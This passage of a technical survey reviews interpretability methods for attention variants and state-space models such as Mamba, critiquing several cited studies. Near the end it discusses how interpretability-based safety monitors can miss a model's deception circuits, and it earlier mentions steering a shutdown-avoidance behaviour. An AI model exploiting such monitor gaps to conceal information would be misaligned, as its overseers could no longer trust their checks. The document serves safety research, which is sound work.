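output at i = sum over j of a_ij (W_O W_V) x_j

where the weights a_ij, which make up the attention pattern, come from a softmax over the scores. The query-key product determines where the head attends, and the value-output product determines what it copies. Training fixes both, so researchers can study them separately and without any input text. Position complicates the first product. Many models use rotary embeddings, which rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position, so the matrix between x_i and x_j changes with distance.

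### Why a head attends where it does

The attribution graphs described earlier hold attention patterns fixed, so they don't show why a head attends to one token rather than another. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original graph traced the answer to the earlier "Sally" but did not show why heads attended to that token.

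In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) split attention scores into contributions from pairs of features. If the residual stream at each position is a sum of sparse autoencoder (SAE) features, the score is a sum over pairs, each with one feature from the query position and one from the key position. Suppose the query position has two features, with strengths 2 and 1, and the key position has one, with strength 3. If the query-key product gives the two pairs interactions of 0.5 and −0.2, the first pair contributes 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 and the second contributes 1 × 3 × (−0.2) = −0.6, for a score of 2.4.

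In the "Sally" example, the important heads combined a general search for names with a search for names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from these heads' keys, the model predicted generic names. They had to intervene on roughly 3 to 10% of all heads, but fewer than half as many when they froze the other heads' attention patterns, so later heads seem to compensate for the intervention.

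The method also explained part of how the model answers multiple-choice questions. The heads attended to the right option because it carried a "correct answer" feature, and moving that feature to a wrong option changed the model's choice. Error nodes hid how the model had computed the feature.

A key's attention weight depends on the scores of competing keys as well as its own. A key with a score of 5 gets 73% of the attention if its only competitor scores 4, but 12% if the competitor scores 7. Kamath and colleagues can list the contributions at every position, but they have to look for important competitors by hand. Their features also come from SAEs, so the earlier doubts about SAEs apply.

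Other researchers analyze the query-key product without an SAE. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) used singular value decomposition to split the product into pairs of directions, one for the query and one for the key, and found that a few pairs often account for an attention score. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) found that, in a toy model, a few pairs explained a score only if the tokens contained features that the head had learned to match. In the open Pythia models, the number of pairs needed generally fell during training. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) statistically compared queries and keys to find small subspaces that people can label.

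### Superposition across heads

An attention head can perform several unrelated functions, as a neuron can. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, examined a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that earlier work had linked to measuring the width of a line of text. On ordinary text, it also attended between the pieces of long words and from the end of a year to its beginning, since the tokenizer splits 1776 into "1" and "776". When the team tested each year in turn, the head attended strongly only up to 1986, although the behaviour had seemed to cover 1000 to 1999. *Beyond Components* (2025) also found separate functions along different directions inside one head.

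An attention head can do several jobs without superposition because its output has many dimensions, often 64 or 128. For example, it can write information about years along one direction and information about line widths along another. A neuron writes along a single direction, so later layers need other neurons to tell its meanings apart.

Superposition across heads is the reverse case, in which one behaviour is spread over several heads. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues looked for it with multi-token transcoders, which imitate an attention layer using sparse features. Each feature moves between positions using its own mixture of the original heads' patterns. When the researchers tied every feature to one head, the transcoder needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error, and the features made less sense.

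In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained replacement layers with thousands of small heads, each writing along one direction. About 25% of these small heads drew on several of the original heads. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes an earlier example, a feature for being inside a question that starts with "Which". It depended on three heads, each explaining more than 10% of its variance.

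These results show that behaviours draw on several heads, but those heads might all do the same interpretable job in parallel. In that case, a transcoder that can use all of them would outperform one tied to a single head, even without superposition. Luger and colleagues, who work at Anthropic like Jermyn and colleagues, wrote in 2026 that they suspected superposition across heads but had no confirmed example in a real language model. To confirm it, they would want to see a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any one head and becomes clear only when several heads are studied together.

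### Grouped-query attention

In grouped-query attention (GQA), each head has its own query and output matrices, but each group of heads shares one key matrix and one value matrix. For head h in group g, the two products become W_Q,hᵀ W_K,g and W_O,h W_V,g. Each query head still has its own attention pattern and pair of products, so the methods above still apply. Singh's survey of attention methods, *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), gives GQA the same interpretability score as standard attention, although the scores are one person's judgement.

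He and colleagues provide better evidence, because one of the models they studied was Llama 3.1 8B, which uses GQA. When the model was given "36+62=", three of the replacement heads carried information about the first number to the final position. One was active for numbers from 27 to 43, another for last digits from 4 to 6, and the third for last digits from 6 to 8, so 36 is the only number that fits all three.

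Sharing key-value heads forces more information into fewer dimensions. In *Muse Glimmer 30B*, two key-value heads serve 32 query heads, so all of a layer's keys for one token fit into 256 numbers, compared with 4,096 if every query head had its own keys. This might increase superposition within the keys and values, but it is unclear whether anyone has measured this.

Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, argues that GQA makes circuits easier to find. The study compared three Pythia models, which use standard attention, with three Qwen2.5 models, which use GQA. It covered three tasks:

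- naming the recipient in the two-person sentences described earlier
- induction, which means predicting the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, here in random sequences
- completing facts such as "The capital of France is".

The table shows how many heads Venkatesh had to remove, starting with the most important, to cut performance by 80%. The last column uses facts that all the models in a family got right.

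| Model | Attention | Two-person task | Induction | Factual recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | Standard | 5 | More than 20 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Standard | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | Standard | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | GQA | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GQA | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GQA | 1 | 6 | 1 |

Pythia-160M could not do the induction task at all, so its figure is not very informative. In the text, Venkatesh reports eight ablations for factual recall in Qwen2.5-0.5B, but the results table lists one.

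Venkatesh concludes that attention type is a better predictor of circuit concentration than model size. Most large deployed models use GQA or something similar, so they may be easier to analyze than researchers assume. The same heads mattered for easy and hard facts in Qwen, whereas the important heads differed between the two in Pythia. Venkatesh suggests a safety monitor built on a GQA circuit would therefore behave more consistently.

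### Problems with the Pythia–Qwen comparison

Venkatesh acknowledges that the two model families also differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe. The factual prompts differed too, since the Pythia models completed sentences and the Qwen models answered questions. Any of these differences could affect which heads matter.

One ablation also removes more from a GQA model. Venkatesh ablated heads by zeroing their values, and in Qwen2.5-7B each key-value head supplies values to seven query heads, so zeroing it disables all seven. For the two-person task in Qwen2.5-1.5B, the five most important heads are heads 6 to 10 in layer 0, which all share one key-value head. The top five in each of the other Qwen models also share one. In each model, the top five are therefore probably the same ablation counted five times.

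For induction, the six ablations in Qwen2.5-1.5B disabled at most 36 of the model's 336 query heads (11%), while the 22 in Pythia-1.4B disabled 22 of 384 (6%). The Qwen figure would be lower if some of the six ablations fell in the same group, but comparing 22 ablations with 6 clearly exaggerates the difference.

In both of the larger Qwen models, the same layer-0 key-value head was the most important one for the two-person task and for factual recall. These tasks have little in common, so the head is unlikely to be a dedicated circuit for both. Removing it may instead corrupt the input to every later layer and disable the model generally, which would also explain why the same heads mattered for easy and hard facts.

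As a control, Venkatesh removed a random head from the middle layers, which did no harm. Removing a different key-value head from layer 0 would be a better control, and measuring the loss on ordinary text would also help. Venkatesh attributes the same 97.2% drop in Qwen2.5-1.5B's factual accuracy both to removing one key-value head and to removing all attention in layer 0, so it is unclear how much damage removing the one head does.

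The Pythia figures for factual recall are unstable too. Pythia-6.9B needed 93 ablations on the facts that all three Pythia models could recall, but only four on the larger set that it could recall. The induction result is harder to dismiss, because the strongest induction heads in the larger Qwen models are in the middle of the network, not at layer 0.

To settle the question, researchers could train pairs of models, one with standard attention and the other with grouped-query attention (GQA), on the same data with the same tokenizer and number of parameters. They would repeat this with several random seeds. In each model, they would replace the output of one query head at a time with its average, leaving the other heads in its group intact. They would then remove heads from both models in groups of equal size while tracking the loss on ordinary text.

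If the GQA model still needed fewer single-head removals, GQA would in fact concentrate circuits. If the gap appeared only when comparing whole-group removals in the GQA model with single-head removals in the standard model, the ablation method would be responsible. Researchers could reduce the compute needed for this test by converting a copy of a trained standard model to GQA, as Ainslie and colleagues did in 2023, and giving the converted and unconverted copies the same extra training.

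### Compressed keys and values

Multi-head latent attention (MLA), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in DeepSeek-V2, stores one compressed vector c for each token and layer. Each head computes its own keys and values from it:

c = RMSNorm(W_D x)

k_h = W_K,h c

v_h = W_V,h c

Each head also uses a small additional key, computed directly from x, to which the model applies the rotary embedding.

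Each head still has an attention pattern, and each score is exactly the sum of a part from c and a part from the rotary key. Researchers could therefore trace the part from c to pairs of features without accounting for rotation. The part from the rotary key may depend on more than position, because that key is computed from the whole residual stream.

Patching c in MLA is less selective because it changes both where every head in the layer attends and what it copies. To separate these effects, a researcher has to patch a single head's keys or values after the model has computed them from c.

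S, Sojitra and Chauhan (2026) describe *Through the Bottleneck* as the first interpretability study of MLA. They trained a 24-layer model with 114 million parameters and compared linear probes on c, which has 128 entries, with linear probes on the residual stream, which has 512. The table shows the probes' accuracy at layer 12.

| Property | Probe on c | Probe on the stream |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the token refers to a character | 95.5% | 95.5% |
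| Part of speech | 89.1% | 97.5% |
| Which token it is | 73.4% | 96.5% |
| Position, in 16 ranges | 21.7% | 37.2% |

Some positional information remains in c, because the position can be recovered from it more often than the 6.25% expected from guessing. Much of the token's identity is also lost. These results don't fully support the paper's conclusion that c keeps content and discards position.

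S and colleagues detected five induction heads, all in layer 12, and suggest that the shared vector makes such heads more likely to form in the same layer. These heads scored only 0.19 to 0.25 on the induction measure, whereas the best previous-token heads scored above 0.94 on the previous-token measure. S and colleagues trained one model with one random seed, without a matched standard model for comparison, and they warn that the results may not hold for models thousands of times larger.

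### Sliding windows

In a sliding-window layer, each token can attend only to the most recent tokens. In the *ZGCM-1* (2026) model, 27 of the 32 layers use a window of 128 tokens, and the other five attend to the whole text. A head that directly connects tokens 1,000 positions apart must be in one of those five layers, which makes it easier to find.

Information can also travel further than the 127 positions that one local layer can move it, because later layers can move it again. Five local layers in a row can carry it up to 635 positions. This makes attention patterns harder to read, because the tokens along the way may have nothing to do with the information they carry. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, Luger and colleagues found a head that attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a" before it, where an earlier head had written features about Zambia.

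Muse Glimmer applies rotary embeddings only in its local layers, so the query-key product in its global layers doesn't change with the distance between tokens. This may help with long-range attention.

*Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) compared Gemma 3 4B, which mixes local and global layers, with Llama 3 8B, which has only global layers. Over the same series of tests, the excess kurtosis of the attention distribution rose from 2.7 to 9.1 in Gemma and fell from 2.3 to 0.9 in Llama. As in the Pythia–Qwen comparison, the models differ in too many other ways to conclude that Gemma's local layers caused the difference.

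### Learned sparse attention

The model in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) selects tokens by content instead of distance. A small component called the lightning indexer scores every earlier token, and the main heads attend only to those with the highest scores. *Gated Sparse Attention* (2026) gives the score of an earlier token s for the current token t as

I(t, s) = sum over j of w_j × ReLU(q_j · k_s)

where j runs over a few small indexer heads and the weights w_j depend on the current token. According to *IndexCache* (2026), the model keeps 2,048 tokens. DeepSeek first trained the indexer alone to match the layer's full attention, combined across heads, and then trained the whole model with selection switched on.

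An attention weight of zero can now occur because the head gave the token a very low score or because the indexer excluded it. If a token would have received 30% of a head's attention but the indexer ranks it 2,049th, one place below the cutoff, the head's query-key product can't explain why the token is missing. A tiny patch could move the token up one place and restore its weight, much as a patch can switch experts in an MoE layer.

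Researchers could extend feature-pair attribution to the indexer, because each dot product q_j · k_s splits into feature pairs in the same way. This would show which features raised a token's score above the cut-off, at least with the weights w_j held fixed.

So far, the evidence about what indexers select comes mostly from plots. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) shows the selections of several groups of heads in another model. Every group favoured nearby tokens and the start of the text, but the groups differed in which distant positions they selected. This is reassuring because ordinary attention has similar patterns, but average patterns can't show whether the indexer sometimes excludes a rare but important token.

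*Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) describes 41 global attention layers in DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In 21 of them, an indexer keeps the top 512 entries. The other 20 read a cache compressed 128 to 1. If one entry in the compressed cache combines 128 tokens, an attention weight of 40% on that entry doesn't show which of the tokens mattered. To find out, a researcher would also have to analyze the compression.

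### Attention sinks and gated attention

Softmax makes a head's weights sum to one even when no earlier token is relevant. Many heads then put most of their weight on an uninformative token, called an attention sink, which is usually the first in the text. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 15-billion-parameter MoE model put 46.7% of its attention on the first token, averaged over layers. Sinks clutter attention patterns, but they help researchers recognize when a head is doing little.

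Qiu and colleagues added a gate after the weighted sum of values. The gate multiplies each entry of a head's result by a number between 0 and 1, computed from the stream at the current position, so a head can shut off its output without a sink. The average gate value was only 0.12, and attention to the first token fell to 4.8%. Perplexity fell from 6.03 to 5.76, and the model's largest activations shrank from about 1,053 to 94. Gating the values before the sum shrank these activations almost as much but left 29.7% of attention on the first token, so sinks don't depend on huge activations.

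Without sinks, attention patterns are easier to read, but they no longer show on their own what a head moved, because the gate also scales the output. If a head puts 90% of its attention on a token and its gate is 0.05, the token's value enters the output with a factor of 0.045. With 20% attention and a gate of 0.9, the factor is 0.18, four times as large. A tool that compares only attention weights would wrongly rank the first case higher.

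The gate also comes between the value and output matrices, so the head applies W_O G_i W_V instead of the fixed product W_O W_V. G_i is a diagonal matrix of gate values that changes with every token. Researchers could freeze the gates for one prompt, as they freeze attention patterns, but the resulting graph would omit the features that opened or closed them.

Qiu and colleagues also tested a simpler version with one gate value per head. This gate only scales W_O W_V by a single number, so researchers can still study the product from the weights. The simpler version reduced attention to the first token to 7.3% and reached a perplexity of 5.79, nearly as good as the full gate's, while adding 1.6 million parameters instead of 201 million.

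The full gate might have its own advantage, because it acts on each entry of the value vectors separately and so gives them a privileged basis. The rotation argument shows that the value vectors of an ordinary head have no such basis, like the residual stream. Experiments would have to test whether a privileged basis makes the entries more monosemantic.

### Which variants have been tested

| Variant | Interpretability evidence | Main missing test |
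|---|---|---|
| Grouped-query | Replacement heads in Llama 3.1 8B (He and colleagues); head ablations in Qwen2.5 (Venkatesh) | Comparison with a matched standard model |
| Latent | Probes and head scores in one small model (S and colleagues) | Circuits in a large model |
| Sliding-window | Head visualizations for Gemma 3 1B (Luger and colleagues) | Tracing information relayed over long distances |
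| Learned sparse | Plots of selected positions (*MiniMax Sparse Attention*) | Interventions on the indexer |
| Gated | Measurements of sinks and gate values (Qiu and colleagues) | Circuits that include the gates |

Developers also combine these variants, so testing each one separately may not be enough. Muse Glimmer has GQA, sliding windows and gates, and DeepSeek-V3.2 adds its indexer to latent attention. Kamath and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that the basic idea of their method extends to all the common attention designs they knew of. DeepSeek-V3.2 came out later that year, and explaining its attention would also require accounting for which tokens the indexer excluded.

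## State-space and hybrid models

Grouped-query attention and the other variants above shrink the KV cache, but in most models that use them, the cache still grows with the text. A state-space model (SSM) such as Mamba instead stores past information in a fixed-size state, which it updates at every token. This saves memory, but it removes the keys, values and attention patterns that researchers use to trace information between positions. Many recent open models are hybrids, which combine SSM layers with a few attention layers.

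### The state update

An SSM layer works on many channels, each a single number per token. With x_t for a channel's input at token t and h_t for its state, the layer computes

h_t = A_t h_(t−1) + B_t x_t

y_t = C_t h_t

A_t sets how much of the old state the layer keeps, B_t sets how strongly it writes the new token, and C_t sets how it reads the state. In Mamba, which Gu and Dao introduced in 2023, the current token influences all three. Much of this influence passes through one number, the timestep Δ. The larger Δ is, the more the new token overwrites the old state.

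The table shows how a state with one entry, starting at zero, changes over three tokens. In a real model, each channel's state has several entries.

| Token | Input x | A | B | C | State h | Output y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |

The last state is 0.8 × 2.5 + 1 × 1 = 3. Many other inputs would also produce 3, so researchers can't recover the tokens from the state alone.

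### Hidden attention

Substituting each state into the next equation recovers the contribution of each token:

y_3 = C_3 A_3 A_2 B_1 x_1 + C_3 A_3 B_2 x_2 + C_3 B_3 x_3

y_3 = 0.8 x_1 + 0.4 x_2 + 2 x_3

The numbers 0.8, 0.4 and 2 act as attention weights. Ali, Zimerman and Wolf introduced this view in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* (2024) and plotted these weights for a 130-million-parameter Mamba model beside the attention patterns of Pythia-160M. In both models, the links between distant tokens appeared in deeper layers. The two sets of plots looked similar, though visual resemblance is only weak evidence that the layers perform the same function.

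Unlike attention weights, hidden attention weights need not sum to one, and they can be negative. They are also less flexible. In the example, token 1 has twice the weight of token 2, and this ratio stays the same at every later position because later tokens multiply both weights by the same factors. An attention head could favour token 2 at one position and token 1 at the next. A state with more entries can also change the ratio to some extent, since C_t can read different entries at different times, but the number of entries is fixed however long the text is. Researchers commonly blame the compression of text into this fixed-size state for the poor performance of SSMs at copying text and looking up exact details.

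The basic weights also leave out much of what a Mamba layer does. The layer first mixes residual stream coordinates to form its channels. A short convolution then blends each position with the few positions before it. After the state update, a gate computed from the current token multiplies each channel, and another matrix mixes the channels.

The convolution alone can change which token seems most important. Suppose it averages each input with the previous one, leaving aside the activation function that follows. The weights 0.8, 0.4 and 2 then apply to averages, and the weights on the tokens become 0.6, 1.2 and 1, so token 2 has the largest weight instead of token 3. If the gate at the third position is 0.05, none of the three tokens contributes much through this channel.

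Zimerman and colleagues added these missing parts in *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation* (2024). They wrote a whole Mamba layer as a product of matrices for the convolution, the activation function, the state update and the gate. *Differential Mamba* (2025) notes that the same approach covers other recurrent designs, including RWKV and Griffin.

Even the full matrix describes only one run, because A_t, B_t and C_t depend on the tokens. Suppose a different second token set A_2 to zero, erasing token 1 from the state. The matrix for that run would give token 1 a weight of zero, although the change in token 2 caused this.

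There are also too many matrices to inspect. The original Mamba has a separate matrix for every channel. *LaTIM* (2025) gives the example of a 370-million-parameter model with 48 layers of 1,024 channels each, which produces about 49,000 matrices for one text. Pythia-1.4B, a much larger transformer, produces 384, one for each attention head. LaTIM rearranges the layer's computation to give a single measure of how much each token contributes to each output, for both Mamba and its successor Mamba-2.

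MambaLRP (Rezaei Jafari et al., 2024) attributes a prediction to the input tokens instead of mapping each layer. It adapts layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the predicted token's score and works backwards through the network, dividing the score among each layer's inputs. This gives each input token a score but doesn't identify the algorithm that turns the tokens into the prediction.

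### Linear attention

State-space models are closely related to linear attention, which removes the softmax from ordinary attention. Without a softmax, the output for query q_i is

sum over j of v_j (k_j · q_i) = S_i q_i, where S_i = sum over j of v_j k_jᵀ

The matrix S_i has a fixed size, so the model can add each new key and value to it and then discard them. In SSM notation, the key acts as B, the value as x and the query as C. Singh similarly compares ordinary attention to an SSM whose state grows with the text.

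A small state forces stored items to interfere. Suppose each value is a single number, and the model stores 3 under the key (1, 0) and 5 under (0, 1). The state is (3, 5), and the query (1, 0) correctly returns 3. If the model then stores 10 under the key (0.6, 0.8), the state becomes (9, 13), and the same query returns 9. Features in superposition interfere in the same way. According to Barez and colleagues, transformer research hasn't addressed whether recurrent states exhibit superposition.

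Gated DeltaNet, a recent form of linear attention, reduces interference by erasing before it writes. It updates the state by

S_t = α_t S_(t−1) (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) + β_t v_t k_tᵀ

where α_t controls how much of the whole state survives and β_t controls how fully the new value replaces the old one. If both equal 1, storing 7 under the key (1, 0) changes the state (3, 5) to (7, 5). Plain linear attention would give (10, 5). Researchers can still unroll this update into token-to-token weights, but a later token with a similar key can now remove an earlier token's weight.

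The update rule in these models is still changing, and any tool that relies on its exact form has to change too. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) controls erasing and writing separately, which raised the average score on nine benchmarks from 52.1 to 53.1 in a purely recurrent model and from 52.3 to 54.0 in a hybrid.

### Which tools carry over

Each Mamba layer adds its output to a residual stream, so researchers can train probes and SAEs on the stream and add steering vectors to it, as they do in a transformer. However, the stream receives only what the layer reads from its state. If a two-entry state is (3, 5) and the current read vector C_t is (1, 0), the layer outputs 3, and a probe on that output can't detect the 5, even though a later token could still read it.

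Transcoders need more adaptation. The original Mamba has no separate MLPs for them to approximate, because each block combines moving information between positions with the rest of the computation. Hybrids such as Qwen3.5 do have MLPs.

Hidden attention can replace attention patterns, with the omissions described above. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) ablated individual channels instead of heads, using a form of the induction task described earlier. Removing the 5 to 10% of channels with the highest attribution scores reduced recall more than removing random channels did. The paper calls these channels "functionally analogous" to induction heads but doesn't claim that each head has a matching channel.

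Patching the link between two tokens is harder. In a transformer, a researcher can stop one position from attending to another and leave everything else alone. An SSM has no separate link between tokens, but the researcher can subtract a token's contribution from the state before the layer uses it. In the three-token example, token 2 contributed 0.8 × 0.25 × 2 = 0.4 to the last state. Subtracting this lowers the state from 3 to 2.6 and the output from 6 to 5.2. Token 2 also halved what remained of token 1, and the subtraction doesn't undo that. Copying an entire state from another run includes both effects, but that state combines the contributions of all the tokens so far.

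### Early tests on Mamba and RWKV

*Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) tested three interpretability methods on Mamba and RWKV, a recurrent design based on linear attention. Its clearest comparison was between a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba and BTLM-3B, a transformer pretrained on the same dataset.

To steer the models, they used multiple-choice questions about seven behaviours, such as sycophancy and a wish to avoid shutdown. For each behaviour, they averaged the activations for answers that showed it, subtracted the average for answers that didn't, and added the difference to the residual stream. The largest change in the probability of a behaviour was 0.15 in Mamba and 0.2 in BTLM. Sycophancy hardly changed in either model.

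Steering vectors for the recurrent state also worked, but steering the state and the residual stream together had less effect than the sum of the separate effects, probably because steering the stream already changes the state. In RWKV, adding a "write in French" vector to the state once, just before the model's reply, produced a whole story in French. Steering the stream usually requires adding the vector at every generated token.

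The second method was the tuned lens, which trains a linear map at each layer to turn the residual stream into a prediction of the next token. These predictions improve steadily with depth in transformers, and they also did in Mamba and RWKV. The simpler logit lens, which applies the model's final matrix directly, worked badly in Mamba's early layers. Mamba uses the same matrix to embed input tokens and to score output tokens, so in early layers the lens returned the input token.

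In the third test, Paulo and colleagues checked whether probes can find a correct answer that a model doesn't give. They fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and wrongly when it mentioned Bob. They then trained probes on easy Alice questions and tested them on hard Bob questions. The table gives AUROC, the same measure as the AUC used earlier. The transformer's score on contrasting pairs is the average of its results on the eleven tasks, because the paper's summary figure of 0.52 doesn't match those results.

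| Method | Mamba | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Logistic regression | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Logistic regression on contrasting pairs | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Detecting Bob prompts as anomalies, using logistic regression | 0.79 | 0.84 |

On hard Bob questions about addition, the difference-of-means probe scored 0.73 and Mamba's own output scored 0.31, so the probe recovered correct answers that the model wasn't giving. But the averages combine very different scores across tasks, from 0.98 on sentiment to about 0.5 on squaring and modular addition. Mamba could barely do modular addition even in Alice's prompts, which may explain the probe's failure on that task. Mamba did better at squaring, scoring 0.77, so its activations should have contained information about the correct answers that a probe could detect.

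Two other studies from 2024 tested circuit methods, which Paulo and colleagues did not. Sharma, Atkinson and Bau adapted ROME, a method that locates where a transformer recalls a fact and then edits the weights there. They located factual associations in Mamba's middle layers. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso adapted the analysis of the two-person task described earlier, using gradients to score connections separately at each token position. Barez and colleagues say that the success of such adaptations varies, so the Mamba version of a tool may not work as well as the original.

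### Do Mamba and transformers learn the same features?

Labels and findings from transformers might help researchers interpret SSMs if the two architectures learned the same features. In *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues compared Mamba-130M with Pythia-70M on 10 million tokens of Wikipedia. They took one SAE from the middle of each model and recorded which tokens activated each feature. For every Mamba feature, they found the Pythia feature with the highest Jaccard similarity, which is the number of tokens where both are active divided by the number where at least one is.

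One study reports that 99.98% of Mamba's features align with a Pythia feature. But it counts features as aligned if their similarity is above 0.35, a cut-off chosen after seeing the data, and the highest similarity was only 0.41. If two features are each active on 1,000 tokens and have a similarity of 0.4, they are both active on about 570 tokens, and each is active on about 430 tokens where the other is not.

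Chance could also produce such scores if the features are active often enough. Two unrelated features that are each active on 52% of tokens have an expected similarity of 0.35. Nearly all of the 12,288 Mamba features had best scores between 0.35 and 0.41. That range is strangely narrow for features that supposedly represent different concepts, and frequent activation might explain it. Shuffling the tokens in one model and then comparing the features would show how much similarity to expect by chance, but Nagaraj and colleagues acknowledge that they lack such a baseline.

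They also found a Mamba feature that responds to times in tables, slashes in web addresses, the hyphen in "K-12" and capitals in foreign words. Its closest match in Pythia responded only to line breaks after times in tables. They suggest that Mamba's limited state forces it to combine unrelated items. However, Mamba's SAE had 12,288 features while Pythia's had 32,768, and a smaller dictionary can combine concepts that a larger one separates. The comparison also covers only one pair of features, so it can't establish that Mamba is more polysemantic or that the models share most of their concepts.

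### Steering a bottleneck

In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tried to use interpretability to improve Mamba. They looked for a layer that forces information through a small part of the network, and identified layer 20 of Mamba-130M. Removing that layer changed the model's predictions hundreds of times more than removing either neighbouring layer, as measured by KL divergence (how far two probability distributions differ).

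They then selected parts of the layer whose activations varied strongly with Δ and multiplied those activations by 5 or 2. They chose the multipliers using general text, without tuning them for each task. Across seven SSMs and six benchmarks, they report an average improvement of 8.27%.

The intervention was much broader than the word "bottleneck" suggests. It selected 668 of 768 candidates and amplified 590, or 77% of all candidates. The benchmark evidence is also inconsistent. Mohan and colleagues report that Mamba's largest gain was 17.5% on IFEval, a test of following instructions. But in their comparison of steering targets, Mamba scored 72.5% on IFEval both without steering and with the recommended steering. Other layers and most other targets did worse, so the comparison supports their choice of target only as the least harmful one.

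Mohan and colleagues also built Stable-Mamba, which raised the average on a long-context benchmark from 72.6% to 81.7% at the smallest size. Stable-Mamba includes several architectural changes, including sparse attention, and they didn't test each one separately, so the higher score can't confirm that the bottleneck had limited Mamba's performance.

### The state sink in Mamba-2

*A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (Jiang and Zhang, 2026) gives the clearest warning about finding circuits in SSMs. It studies the state sink in Mamba-2, which is the tendency of Δ to be large at boundary tokens such as line breaks and the beginning-of-text marker. The state sink resembles the attention sinks of transformers but has a different cause, since an SSM has no softmax.

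In the original Mamba, each channel has its own Δ, while Mamba-2 groups channels into heads and uses one Δ per head. Jiang and Zhang called a head a start specialist if its Δ was well above normal on the start marker but not on the other types of token they tested. In the 2.7-billion-parameter Mamba-2, about 5% of heads were start specialists.

Setting these heads' outputs to zero raised the loss on the next eight tokens by 1.84 nats more than removing the same number of random heads. An increase of 1.84 nats makes the correct token about six times less likely. By the usual standards of circuit research, this would be good evidence that these heads form the circuit that handles the start of a text.

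The researchers then picked a second set of the same size, made up of the heads with the highest activation. The two sets shared only 13 of 254 heads, but removing the second did at least as much damage. To check whether the shared heads explained this, they removed the remaining heads in each set separately. The table shows the increase in loss, in nats, compared with removing random heads.

| Model and tokens scored | All specialists | All high-activation heads | Specialists without shared heads | High-activation heads without shared heads |
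|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B, after the start marker | 0.81 | 3.22 | −1.11 | 2.01 |
| 1.3B, line breaks | 1.76 | 8.24 | −1.29 | 3.53 |
| 2.7B, after the start marker | 1.70 | 2.40 | 0.82 | −0.16 |
| 2.7B, line breaks | 6.79 | 7.34 | 6.58 | 1.68 |

A negative number means removing the heads did less damage than removing random ones. In every row, at least one set still mattered without the shared heads, but which one depended on the model and the tokens scored.

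The signal used to identify the specialists also accounted for little of their effect. Changing the input that controls their Δ raised the loss by at most 0.16 nats, whereas removing their outputs raised it by 1.5 to 7.3 nats. This comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat, because the change to Δ left a learned offset in place.

Removing the specialists also stopped the models from retrieving information. Both the 2.7-billion-parameter Mamba-2 and a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba found a fact in a 1,024-token text in all 30 trials before the removal and in none after it. Removing other heads with similarly large Δ activations left retrieval intact in Mamba-2, but the same control destroyed it in the original Mamba, so the result there isn't specific to start specialists.

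Jiang and Zhang suspect that sharing one Δ among many channels makes Mamba-2 circuits harder to locate, because a single gate serves several purposes. They grouped the original Mamba's channels at random to test whether counting in larger units would by itself produce the same pattern, and it did not. This fits their explanation, but the two models also differ in head size, state size and training data.

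### Why several circuits weaken a safety claim

Two sets of heads that both matter could be parts of one larger mechanism or alternative ways of doing the same job. If they were complete alternatives, removing either set should do little harm, because the other would still do the job. In Mamba-2, removing either set was usually harmful, so they look more like overlapping parts of a mechanism that neither set fully captures.

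Both possibilities are a problem for safety. Suppose a developer finds and removes a circuit that makes a model conceal information. If the circuit has an alternative, the model can still conceal information. If the circuit is only part of a larger mechanism, removing it might stop the behaviour in the test cases, but the rest of the mechanism could still produce it in other situations. In both cases, a monitor that watches only the known circuit would miss activity elsewhere.

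The claim that a model has no dangerous circuit is weaker still, because it covers only what researchers searched. Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers state exactly where they looked, for example by reporting that they found no deception circuit among the connections with the top 10% of attribution scores. They also describe how even careful explanations can be replaced. Chughtai and colleagues proposed an algorithm in 2023 to explain how small networks solve a type of algebra problem, Stander and colleagues proposed a different one in 2024, and Wu and colleagues later showed that both accounts were incomplete.

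Jiang and Zhang propose a check that takes little extra work. After finding a circuit with one probe, researchers select components with a different type of probe. They then remove the components that only the first probe selected and, separately, those that only the second selected. If each removal affects the model's behavior, the original circuit is incomplete. If neither does, there could still be a third set of components that does.

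### Hybrid models

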